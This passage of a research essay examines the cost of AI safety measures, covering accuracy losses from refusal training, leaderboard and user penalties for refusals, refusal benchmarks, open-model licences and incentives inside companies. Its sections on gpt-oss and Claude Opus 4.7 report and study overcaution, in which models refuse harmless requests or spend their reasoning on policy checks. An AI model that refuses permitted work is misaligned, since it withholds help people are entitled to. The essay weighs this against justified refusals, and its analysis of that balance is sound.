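DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model less accurate than it was before reasoning training. The 1,000 examples of one-sentence reasoning probably taught it to stop reasoning about everything else too. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points but only halved the number of harmful answers. For each point of reduction in harmful answers, SafeChain reduced accuracy about half as much as DirectRefusal.

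The SafeChain figure is also less certain. AIME has only 30 questions, so the ten-point fall there is a difference of three questions, which accounts for almost half of the fall in the average.

Two other reasoning models of the same size, a DeepSeek model and LIMO32B, were tested on the science questions alone, and each lost about 15 points with DirectRefusal. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost 1 point and LIMO32B lost 8. LIMO32B's harmful answers also rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%, so SafeChain lowered its score without making it safer.

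Jiang and colleagues had reported much better results. They trained two smaller DeepSeek models, R1-7B and R1-8B, on the whole SafeChain dataset and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems and three of coding problems. The average score rose from 53.6% to 58.2% for R1-7B and from 48.5% to 54.3% for R1-8B, so the tax was −4.6 and −5.8 points respectively.

These gains are weak evidence that SafeChain improves performance. Most of R1-7B's gain came from one coding test, HumanEval, where its score rose from 39.0% to 63.4%. The team also trained the same model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same requests. GPT-3.5 is an older OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of reasoning, yet training on its answers raised the score to 62.2%, so SafeChain's careful reasoning probably wasn't the cause. Most of R1-8B's gain came from answering 13 AIME questions correctly instead of 5. The safer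 conclusion is that SafeChain did no measurable harm overall. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers, however, lowered R1-7B's score on a harder coding test from 39.3% to 14.5%, so a safety tax appears in this study as well.

SafeChain also improved safety less than the GPT-3.5 answers did. On one set of harmful requests, R1-7B's share of safe answers rose from 36.4% to 53.4% with SafeChain and to 95.2% with the GPT-3.5 answers.

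The two experiments differ in at least four ways that could explain the disagreement:

- Huang and colleagues trained only on harmful questions, while over half of the 40,000 examples in the full SafeChain dataset are harmless requests with helpful answers. A model that sees only refusals has no reminder of what it should still do.
- They used a learning rate five times as high, which means that each step of training changed the model more. They also went through their examples five times, compared with twice for Jiang and colleagues.
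- A larger DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain answers, so the examples resembled what R1-7B and R1-8B would have written anyway. They were less familiar to s1.1-32B.
- Only Jiang and colleagues tested coding, which is where R1-7B improved.

The DeepSeek model that lost only 1 point in the *Safety Tax* experiments fits the third explanation. It is also the closest match between the two studies, and their results nearly agree in this case.

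### Methods that shrink the tax

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the familiarity explanation directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. One of them also worked on *Safety Tax*, so this isn't an independent check. They used s1.1-7B, a model that averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before any safety training. They asked it to rewrite each safety example in its own words, discarded failed rewrites, and trained it on the result with every other setting unchanged.

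| Safety dataset | Score after ordinary training | Tax | Score after training on rewritten examples | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 39.3 | 48.7% | 9.1 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 17.1 | 44.1% | 13.7 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 36.7 | 42.3% | 15.5 |

The rewritten examples kept the model safe, with 96 to 98% of answers rated safe on average. This is good evidence that unfamiliar wording causes much of the performance loss, though even the best result leaves a noticeable loss of 9 points. The team also capped each answer, including its reasoning, at 5,000 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). On one test the original reasoning model scored half as much as an ordinary model of the same size, which suggests that the cap was cutting off its answers. If so, the scores partly measure how briefly each model reasons.

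The same team found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, and that reasoning got worse as they added more of the original examples. Some of the loss in reasoning may therefore come from training on far more refusals than necessary. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a related approach, having the model generate its own safety examples, and reports a good balance of safety and reasoning across the Qwen3 family.

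Sun and colleagues went after the tax inside the training procedure. Each training step nudges the model's parameters in some direction. Let g_s be the direction that improves safety and g_r the direction that improves reasoning. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part of the safety nudge that points against reasoning. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the inner product is −1 and the corrected nudge is (0, 2). The model still moves towards safety but no longer moves backwards on reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because it assumes small steps, and the method also trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety data.

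On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general performance fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. On a 14-billion-parameter model, performance rose slightly, from 73.4% to 73.8%. Despite the small change in its average performance, the 7-billion-parameter model scored six points lower on the harder coding test. It also refused 22.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%, even after training intended to prevent such refusals. Mathematics tests can't measure this change because their questions don't look dangerous.

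Claims that a method adds safety without reducing performance deserve some suspicion. *AlphaAlign* (2025) lists "breaking the safety-utility trade-off" among its contributions. When Sun and colleagues compared the method with their own, it scored 5.6 points below the untreated 7-billion-parameter model and 9.0 points below the 14-billion one. They had a reason to want their rival to do badly, and may have put less effort into tuning it. Their own method deserves the same suspicion until somebody else tests it.

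Other training methods may make a model safer with less harm to its performance. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning, where the model practises and receives rewards for good answers, improved both safety and reasoning, while training on fixed examples damaged reasoning. Huang and colleagues used only fixed examples, and acknowledge that their result might not apply to other methods. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) finds that the effect on performance depends on which parts of a model the training changes. When its method changed the parts most involved in reasoning, a Mistral model scored 27.8% on a general knowledge test where guessing gets 25%. The model scored 53.5% when the method changed parts where changes were less likely to harm performance and also corrected for conflicting training updates.

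Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier, by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. Given a good and a bad action to choose between in imaginary scenarios, the resulting model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without those documents. The average score on seven ordinary capability tests fell by at most 4 points. Choosing well between two written options doesn't show that a model would behave well in practice, but the method doesn't require developers to change how they train models.

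*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume that some loss is unavoidable. That seems right. The performance loss is real, but its size depends so heavily on the method that the 30.9-point drop from DirectRefusal is best treated as the result of a crude method.

### From tax to penalty

The argument that the tax leads to a penalty has three steps:

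1. Adding a safety feature lowers a model's scores.
2. Research communities give credit for high scores.
3. People who add safety features therefore lose credit.

The opening claim is false for many features outside the model. A mathematics test contains nothing for a classifier to block, so adding one doesn't change the score unless it misfires. A staged release doesn't change any score. Some methods also steer a trained model while it is answering, without retraining it. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that steering the first few steps of reasoning left accuracy on a visual mathematics test about the same. These features have other drawbacks, such as slower answers and harmless requests blocked by mistake, but these don't appear in the scores that the argument is about.

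The claim is also weak for safety features inside the model, given the methods above that barely reduce performance. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some common ways of training a model to refuse can badly damage its reasoning.

Whether a high score earns credit depends on the audience and on which scores it looks at. Academic papers mostly praise performance, but researchers who propose a safety method can choose a measure that includes safety. Sun and colleagues rank models by the harmonic mean of safety and general performance, a kind of average that is low when either score is low. By that measure, the untreated model came last at all three sizes they compared, even though its general performance was among the best. An academic whose reviewers use this measure has a strong reason to add the safety feature.

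AI companies care about what customers will pay for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an OpenAI paper on RLHF, concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment for its customers than training larger ones. This shows that a company can value a change for reasons that have little to do with a mathematics test. It doesn't show that a pure refusal feature would pay for itself, because RLHF makes a model more helpful as well as safer. Developers who use open models may mind refusals more than a few lost points. Funders worried about catastrophe will probably accept a modest loss of performance if they believe the feature works.

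Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would follow only if the person who adds the feature were judged by the lower score and the feature earned too little credit to make up for the loss. Neither is generally true in academic research. A student who trains refusals into someone else's public model isn't judged by its mathematics score, so a drop in that score doesn't hurt the student. The tax can even give researchers something to publish on. Huang and colleagues wrote a paper measuring it, and other teams have since written papers on reducing it.

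The argument is much stronger for a team that trains a general model and competes on general tests. The team is judged on its score, and a rival without the feature may look better. A 30-point drop would be disastrous, while a 0.7-point drop would matter only in a close race. Keeping the drop small can also add to the team's computing costs. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 specialised processors to apply their method to DeepSeek's largest R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, and that is out of reach for most universities.

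### Features that cannot be free

A defender of the present incentives could reply that they steer researchers away from clumsy safety features and towards ones that don't reduce performance, which companies are far more likely to adopt. This argument has some merit. DirectRefusal is a bad way to make a reasoning model safe, and within about a year researchers had found several better ones. They would have had less reason to look if nobody had cared about the lost accuracy.

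The easiest way to achieve a low safety tax is to do very little. A filter that never blocks anything has a tax of zero. SafeChain leads to much higher reasoning scores than training on GPT-3.5's answers, but it also leaves the model much more likely to help with harmful requests. Pressure to lower the tax produces good safety features only if people measure safety as carefully as performance, and safety is harder to measure.

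Some effective safety features inherently reduce a model's capability or require more computing. Jiang and colleagues found that forcing R1-7B to skip its reasoning raised its share of safe answers from 36.4% to 99.7% on one set of requests, without any training, but this removes the ability that a reasoning model is built for. Forcing a larger model to reason for longer raised its share of safe answers from 55.3% to 86.9%, but required much more computing for every answer. A developer might limit these drawbacks by reserving such measures for requests that a classifier flags as suspicious, though the protection would then depend on the classifier's accuracy.

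Other safety features work by removing an ability. Suppose a developer keeps detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses out of a model because it could help someone start an epidemic. The model should then do worse on an advanced virology exam, and a better training method that restored the score would also restore the danger. The same problem arises with requests that could come from either a security engineer or a criminal. A model that refuses them will fail some honest users, because training can't give it a way to know who is typing. A community that only gives credit for safety features that don't reduce performance would leave these out, including some that guard against the worst harms.

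## How users, leaderboards and open-model developers judge restricted models

A safety feature can annoy users even if it doesn't make a model less capable. When a model refuses a request, the user may vote against the model, abandon the conversation or switch to a competitor. Users don't award research prizes or jobs, so their displeasure doesn't directly reduce researchers' credit. It affects researchers through public rankings, which companies quote when they launch a model and academics use to choose models for comparison.

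### How a refusal becomes a lost contest

On Chatbot Arena, a public website later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Rankings built on such votes commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and predicts that model A beats model B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

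The published ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes. The formula doesn't account for why a model lost, so a loss caused by a refusal counts as much as one caused by a wrong answer.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined 49,938 of these contests, each with one request and two answers. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers, then used it to sort all the answers. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cite law, safety or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. The classifier was right about 88% of the time on labelled answers it hadn't seen.

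| Type of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical warning followed by an answer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. The many ties probably include contests in which both models refused. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32, after adjusting for which models were competing and for the length and relevance of their answers.

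These figures imply that a model loses about 0.35 of a vote, on average, when it refuses, if a tie counts as half a win. Suppose two models are equally good, but one refuses 3% of requests on ethical grounds, which is close to the average in Pasch's data. Its rating would be about 7 points lower by the formula above, or about 24 points lower if it refused 10% of requests. A refusal is very unlikely to win its contest, but a model that seldom refuses loses few points. A gap of 7 points affects the ranking mainly when the leading models are almost level.

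More than half of the penalty for refusals seems unrelated to safety. Technical refusals, such as a model saying it can't see today's prices, lowered the chance of winning by 21 points, even though users have no reason to see them as moralising. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinated falsehoods. The vote therefore measures user satisfaction, which can differ a lot from how well the answer served the user.

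The wording of a refusal also matters. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals did better when they were longer and engaged with the request. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. Answers that gave general information but left out actionable details reduced negative reactions by over 50% compared with flat refusals. Developers can recover some of the lost goodwill without giving up the restriction. The warnings in the table did less well than they appear to, because some of their wins came against outright refusals, and they won 27% of the time against ordinary answers.

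Some leaderboards use a language model instead of human voters to judge responses. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that these automatic judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than people did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A restricted model could therefore rank higher on an automatically judged leaderboard than on one where people vote.

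### What users do after a refusal

When a model refuses a request on Chatbot Arena, visitors can often see the answer it might have given, because the other model has answered. Most people talk to one model at a time and have no second answer to compare. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 models to test whether a refusal makes these people stop.

It would be misleading to compare everyone who met a refusal with everyone who didn't. Models mostly refuse risky requests, and the people who make them tend to leave early whatever the answer. Kireyev got round this by exploiting the randomness in how language models write. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a near-identical request in another, almost as if it had tossed a coin. The method has five steps:

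1. Keep the conversations whose opening request an automatic moderation tool rates as at least slightly risky.
2. Use a language model to label the first answer as a refusal or not.
3. Record whether the user sends another message in the same conversation.
4. Turn each opening request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can recognise near-identical requests.
5. Estimate how often the people who met a refusal would have continued if the model had answered.

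The result is the share of refused conversations that users continued, minus the share they would have continued if the model had answered. Nobody can observe the second share, so the method estimates it from similar requests that the model answered.

In the log of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations contained the same request, word for word, for the synopsis of an invented episode based on the film *Encanto*. The model refused nine times and answered once. After one of the refusals, the user left. A statistical model trained on other conversations had predicted a 29% chance that this user would continue after an answer, so the conversation counts as evidence that refusing reduced the chance of continuing. But the user who got an answer also left, despite a predicted 37% chance of continuing. This suggests that the predictions are too high for requests of this kind,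 so the method lowers its estimate of the loss. The average estimated loss across all 36,410 conversations in the log was 13.4 percentage points.

Kireyev ran the analysis on 19 model-log pairs, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. The LMSYS log comes from a research demonstration site where visitors chose among models, and the WildChat log comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models.

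| Model | Log | Change in share continuing (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | WildChat, risky requests | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | WildChat, risky requests | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | WildChat, risky requests | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
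| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky requests | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky requests | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky requests | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
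| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky requests | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven of the 13 models show a loss of about 3 to 17 points. The other six show no clear effect, though some of their intervals are wide enough to include a sizeable one. Kireyev's adjustment makes a large difference for some models. It cut Koala-13b's gap between refused and answered conversations from 21 points to 3. The loss seems to shrink across the three GPT-4 versions, but their intervals overlap so much that this could be chance.

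The estimates assume that nothing except the content of the request affects both whether a model refuses and whether the user stays. Kireyev calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the results. For six of the 13, it would need to more than triple the odds of a refusal, while a weaker factor could overturn the rest. The method also works worst on the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat is missing from the table because it refused 68% of risky requests, which left too few answered ones to compare.

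Users who continue a conversation after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. Among users who sent a non-empty message after a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to get round the refusal. Kireyev attributes GPT-3.5 Turbo's positive figure to an especially persistent group of users. The measure covers only one further message in the same chat, so it can't show whether anyone cancelled a subscription. Both sites also attracted enthusiasts and testers, who may react differently from ordinary customers.

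A fall of at most 17 points in continued conversations is much smaller than the 37-point fall in the chance of winning a vote. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference in this direction is to be expected, because an Arena voter can often see a helpful answer beside the refusal. Researchers who judge public opinion by a leaderboard may therefore overestimate how much refusals bother people in everyday use.

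### Two tests called RefusalBench

Nous Research, a company that makes open-weight models, built RefusalBench to measure how often models refuse requests. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's 166 handwritten requests in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse. A language model judges whether each answer is a refusal. The tested model scores by answering, except in three categories (harm to minors, human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm), where it scores by refusing.

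Nous's own model, Hermes 4, scored highest, with 57.1 when it reasoned before answering. Grok 4 scored 51.3 and GPT-5 scored 11.3. OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had the lowest scores of the 14 entries, at 5.6 and 4.8. The largest Hermes 4 model started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 21.7, so Nous had made it much more compliant. Nous also built the test, which gives higher scores for compliance, and its report lists those scores under "Alignment" in the results table.

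The three reversed categories show that Nous didn't want a model that does whatever anyone asks. But a single total can't show whether a model lost points by refusing an edgy joke or by refusing to help with a serious crime. Nous chose the requests because leading models refuse them, and the test has no matching set of plainly harmless requests, so a low score could come from excessive caution, good judgement or both.

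*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is a test with the same name but almost the opposite purpose. It contains 47 sets of three requests about designing and studying proteins. Within each set, the task stays the same and the target changes. In one set, the model must design a molecule that binds to an ordinary human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on an American list of dangerous agents. The researchers call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use, where dual-use means that the work could serve either medicine or weapons.

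They gave each request five times to 19 models. Refusal rates ran from below 1% to about 95%. To measure whether a model was refusing the right things, they used Youden's J, a statistic borrowed from medical testing:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model's J score is the share of dual-use requests it refuses minus the share of benign requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of dual-use requests and 10% of benign ones scores 0.8, while one that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It refused no more dual-use requests than they did, so its extra refusals were presumably of harmless requests.

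Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which they thought any well-behaved model should refuse. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Ranking models only by how rarely they refuse would put these three near the top.

J is a better measure than a refusal count, but it relies on the assumption that a model ought to refuse the dual-use requests. The researchers say these requests still have a legitimate research context, and a molecule that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. A biologist could reasonably complain that J gives a model credit for refusing to help with medicine. All five researchers work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that presumably gains if models become more willing to help biologists. That might bias them towards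 criticising strict models, but their measure also penalises models that refuse nothing.

### Over-refusal and restriction as such

Kim and Kumar (2026) write in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that safety training often makes models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. It is fair to penalise models for refusing harmless requests. If a nurse asks about fatal doses to avoid giving one, a refusal withholds help without making anyone safer. If rankings penalise such refusals, developers have a good reason to build more accurate safety features.

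Penalising every refusal is harder to defend, because a model is penalised just as heavily for declining to help a poisoner. The person who wanted the answer votes on the response, but the potential victim does not.

Looking at what the model refused should distinguish the two penalties. If users object only to over-refusal, they should accept refusals of dangerous requests. Pasch ran the refused requests through an automatic moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as unsafe. Refusals of flagged requests won 11% of their contests and lost 43%, while refusals of the rest won 7% and lost 55%. Refusals of requests for help with illicit acts did better still, winning 15% and losing 34%.

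Users therefore make some allowance for danger, but a refusal still loses far more often than it wins, even when the tool flags the request as unsafe. This is weak evidence against the view that people only mind mistaken refusals, because the tool can flag a violent short story and miss a dangerous chemistry question. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the user's motive made almost no difference to how people felt about a refusal, which also suggests that people generally dislike being turned down.

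A leaderboard could separate deserved penalties for refusals from undeserved ones by reporting votes on independently rated harmless and harmful requests in different columns. Chatbot Arena has offered a version of its ranking that excludes refusals, but this is only a partial remedy because it removes both kinds of penalty and still gives models no credit for refusing well.

### Competition from less restricted models

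Users who dislike refusals can switch to open-weight models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena to estimate how refusals affect competition. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky requests. The estimates imply that forcing every model to follow the same refusal policy could increase proprietary companies' market share.

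A developer of open models can therefore gain users by making its model refuse less, even if the model is worse in other respects. This commercial reward can also shape research, because a model with more users is more likely to attract people who study and improve it. Outsiders reacted differently to the restrictions on two OpenAI releases six years apart.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, but OpenAI at first published only a version with about 124 million. It said people could use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. It admitted that other groups could reproduce the work, but said the delay would give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

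Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of creating hype, spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. In an essay for The Gradient, Hugh Zhang asked OpenAI to publish the model, comparing it to Photoshop, which people had learned to live with once they knew anyone could fake a photograph. Academics also complained that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims.

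OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had released their own version of the same size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's review of the staged release. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing the full model.

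If nobody misused the smaller versions, critics could say the danger was imaginary, while OpenAI could say it had taken nine months to find this out before the irreversible step of releasing the full model. The absence of known misuse doesn't show which side was right, because well-made propaganda would be hard to detect and the full model had only just been released.

The mockery doesn't seem to have harmed OpenAI for long. The GPT-2 paper became one of the most cited in the field, and in 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only through an online service it controlled. But researchers cited GPT-2 for what it could do, so the citations are weak evidence of what they thought of the staged release.

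### gpt-oss

OpenAI released its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had postponed the launch the month before, saying that the company needed more safety tests and couldn't take the models back once they were out. OpenAI filtered some dangerous material from the training data and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous malicious users could make the larger model, and concluded that it would stay below OpenAI's own threshold for high risk in biology and cyber attacks.

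This time OpenAI published everything at once, and much of the reaction was warm. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read reviews of new models, called the gpt-oss models "really good" in the title of his launch-day post. Within days gpt-oss was the top trending model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Developers liked having a capable reasoning model they could run on their own machines.

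The complaints were about intrusive safeguards. On LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, users posted refusals of harmless requests and examples of the model spending much of its reasoning on whether OpenAI's policy allowed an answer. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, suspected that OpenAI had trained the models largely on text written by other models, partly for safety. He suspected this was why they did well on benchmarks but had little general knowledge. If he was right, the safety measure affected some users even when the model didn't refuse. OpenAI has not published enough about the training data for outsiders to check.

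The low scores on Nous's test fit the complaints, but Nous promotes a competing idea of what a model should be, and its test can't distinguish over-refusal from justified refusal. Kim and Kumar provide more independent evidence. They tested gpt-oss-20b and three other open models on 1,000 harmful requests and found that the models' reasoning rarely explored harmful possibilities. They say this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made, and think this contributes to over-refusal. The experiment used only harmful requests, so it shows a possible cause of the complaints but not how common over-refusal was.

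Developers criticised OpenAI in 2019 for withholding the full GPT-2 and in 2025 for the behaviour of gpt-oss, which it had released. The second criticism was milder and more specific. Someone who dislikes the way gpt-oss refuses requests can still use it for arithmetic, whereas for months only OpenAI and a few partner organisations could use the full GPT-2. Companies seem to lose less goodwill by restricting what a model will answer than by restricting who can have it, though two releases by one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

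### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer can also add a safety feature without changing the model, by publishing it in full under a licence that forbids harmful uses. The licence for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by a large international collaboration of researchers, prohibited uses including disinformation and medical advice. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 also banned a range of harmful uses, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

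In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Contractor, McDuff and colleagues defend behavioural-use licences as a middle way between keeping a model secret and losing all control over how people use it. A licence gives the developer legal grounds to act against a company that misuses the model, and honest users can read in it what the limits are.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, objects on principle to licences that rule out particular uses. Its definition forbids discrimination against any field of activity, so these licences can't qualify, and in 2023 the organisation said that Llama 2's licence was not open source. Many developers also have practical worries. A ban on "harm" may be too vague for a company's lawyers to approve, and a company that combines several models in one product may have to comply with several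 different lists of banned uses. Fraudsters can also ignore the licence, and a university group has little money to sue them.

The practical objection to licences is stronger when they are meant to stop criminals than when they are meant to restrain established companies, which have reputations and assets to lose. But established companies are the users most likely to avoid a model with an unclear licence, so the burden falls mainly on people who were willing to follow the rules.

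Adoption figures don't show a general boycott of licences that restrict use. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023. Many of their owners may not have chosen the restrictions, though, since some of these licences require anyone who publishes a modified model to keep them. Some developers have chosen less restrictive licences. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that restricted uses, then released the March 2025 update under the MIT licence, which doesn't. OpenAI also chose a standard open-source licence for gpt-oss and relied on the model's training to prevent harm.

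Licences don't change a model's responses, so they can't cause over-refusal, lower benchmark scores or lose votes, yet they still attract determined opposition. Some developers evidently object to restriction itself, and a more accurate refusal method would not change their minds.

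## Promotion, launches and computing power inside AI companies

Someone inside a company has to build a safety feature and persuade a manager to release it before users or developers can react to it. Managers rarely explain in public how they hand out promotions, staff and computing power, so most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with people who work on "responsible AI", a term companies use for fairness, privacy, explainability and safety together. Few of these people train refusals or build filters for the most capable models, so their experience is only indirect evidence about explicit safety features. But their position is similar to that of people who do, because they ask product teams to spend time on preventing harm when the teams want to launch.

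### Why prevented harm earns little

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom were doing or had done AI ethics work for technology companies. Interviewees said executives set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams have targets, such as revenue or monthly users, that feed into a company-wide "North Star metric". Staff expect managers to judge them on those targets, so someone who wants a promotion has a reason to launch on time and leave a possible harm unexamined.

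Prevented harm is hard to measure. Suppose a filter delays a launch by a month and halves the chance of a serious incident in the following year, from 2% to 1%. If an incident would cost the company $200 million, the filter saves an average of $2 million that year, which may well be worth the delay. But with or without the filter, there is at least a 98% chance that the year passes without an incident. A manager who insists on the filter therefore launches a month later than one who skips it, usually with no visible benefit. By the usual statistical standards, the company would need about 2,300 launches with the filter and 2,300 without it to detect the difference in incident rates.

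One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, a doctoral student they call James, faced this problem as an intern at a company that made money from user engagement. His job was to find evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before. When other interviewees recommended tools for testing whether a model treats groups fairly, engineers asked them whether the passing score was 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

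The problem is worst for rare, severe harms. A filter for abusive messages, by contrast, can show results within weeks, because complaints fall. A team can also count how many attacks a classifier stops in testing, and a manager could base a promotion on that. Some companies have begun to reward documentation in a similar way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of company staff, including recent ones in which good documentation counted towards performance targets. Documentation doesn't prevent harm by itself, but these cases show that managers can reward unglamorous work if they decide to measure it.

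### Persuasion without authority

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) had described much the same situation in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, based on 26 interviews with people working on responsible AI projects. The most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that managers made poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and that incentives were misaligned. Companies acted mainly under outside pressure. The researchers also ran a workshop at a large machine learning conference, where one recommendation was to give people at several levels of a company veto power.

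Few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed seem to have had such power. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the team if it got in the way of a launch. The staff relied on charm and diplomacy instead. Kate, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make a better product.

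Kate's approach probably works, but it makes safety work harder to see. If a team adopts her suggestion because it improves the product, the company will record it as a quality improvement, and the product team may get the credit. A study that counted promotions for "safety work" would leave her out.

Frequent reorganisations also make work harder for ethics workers, who depend on goodwill. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. Product staff found reorganisations stressful too, but a new boss still values their revenue targets, whereas ethics workers have to win the new boss's support from scratch.

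Some of the resistance also comes from bad timing. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before its planned release, when almost any recommendation meant a delay. Gabriel, who worked at a large technology company, thought that involving ethics staff earlier would remove most of the anger. Some teams also assumed that any change made for fairness would make their models less accurate. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, said he hadn't seen this happen. His experience fits the research on the safety tax, where the loss depends heavily on the method, and it suggests that teams can resist a feature because they wrongly expect it to reduce accuracy.

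### Product managers and the launch

Ethics staff tend to see product managers, who set a team's priorities and get its product to customers, as the people with the power to say no. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, mostly in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs about using generative AI responsibly.

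The product managers didn't think they had much independent power and saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. Peter described many teams and much bureaucracy between a product and its launch, and he trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools he used. If an ethics worker sincerely thinks the product manager decides, and the product manager sincerely thinks somebody else has decided, a harmful feature can get past both of them.

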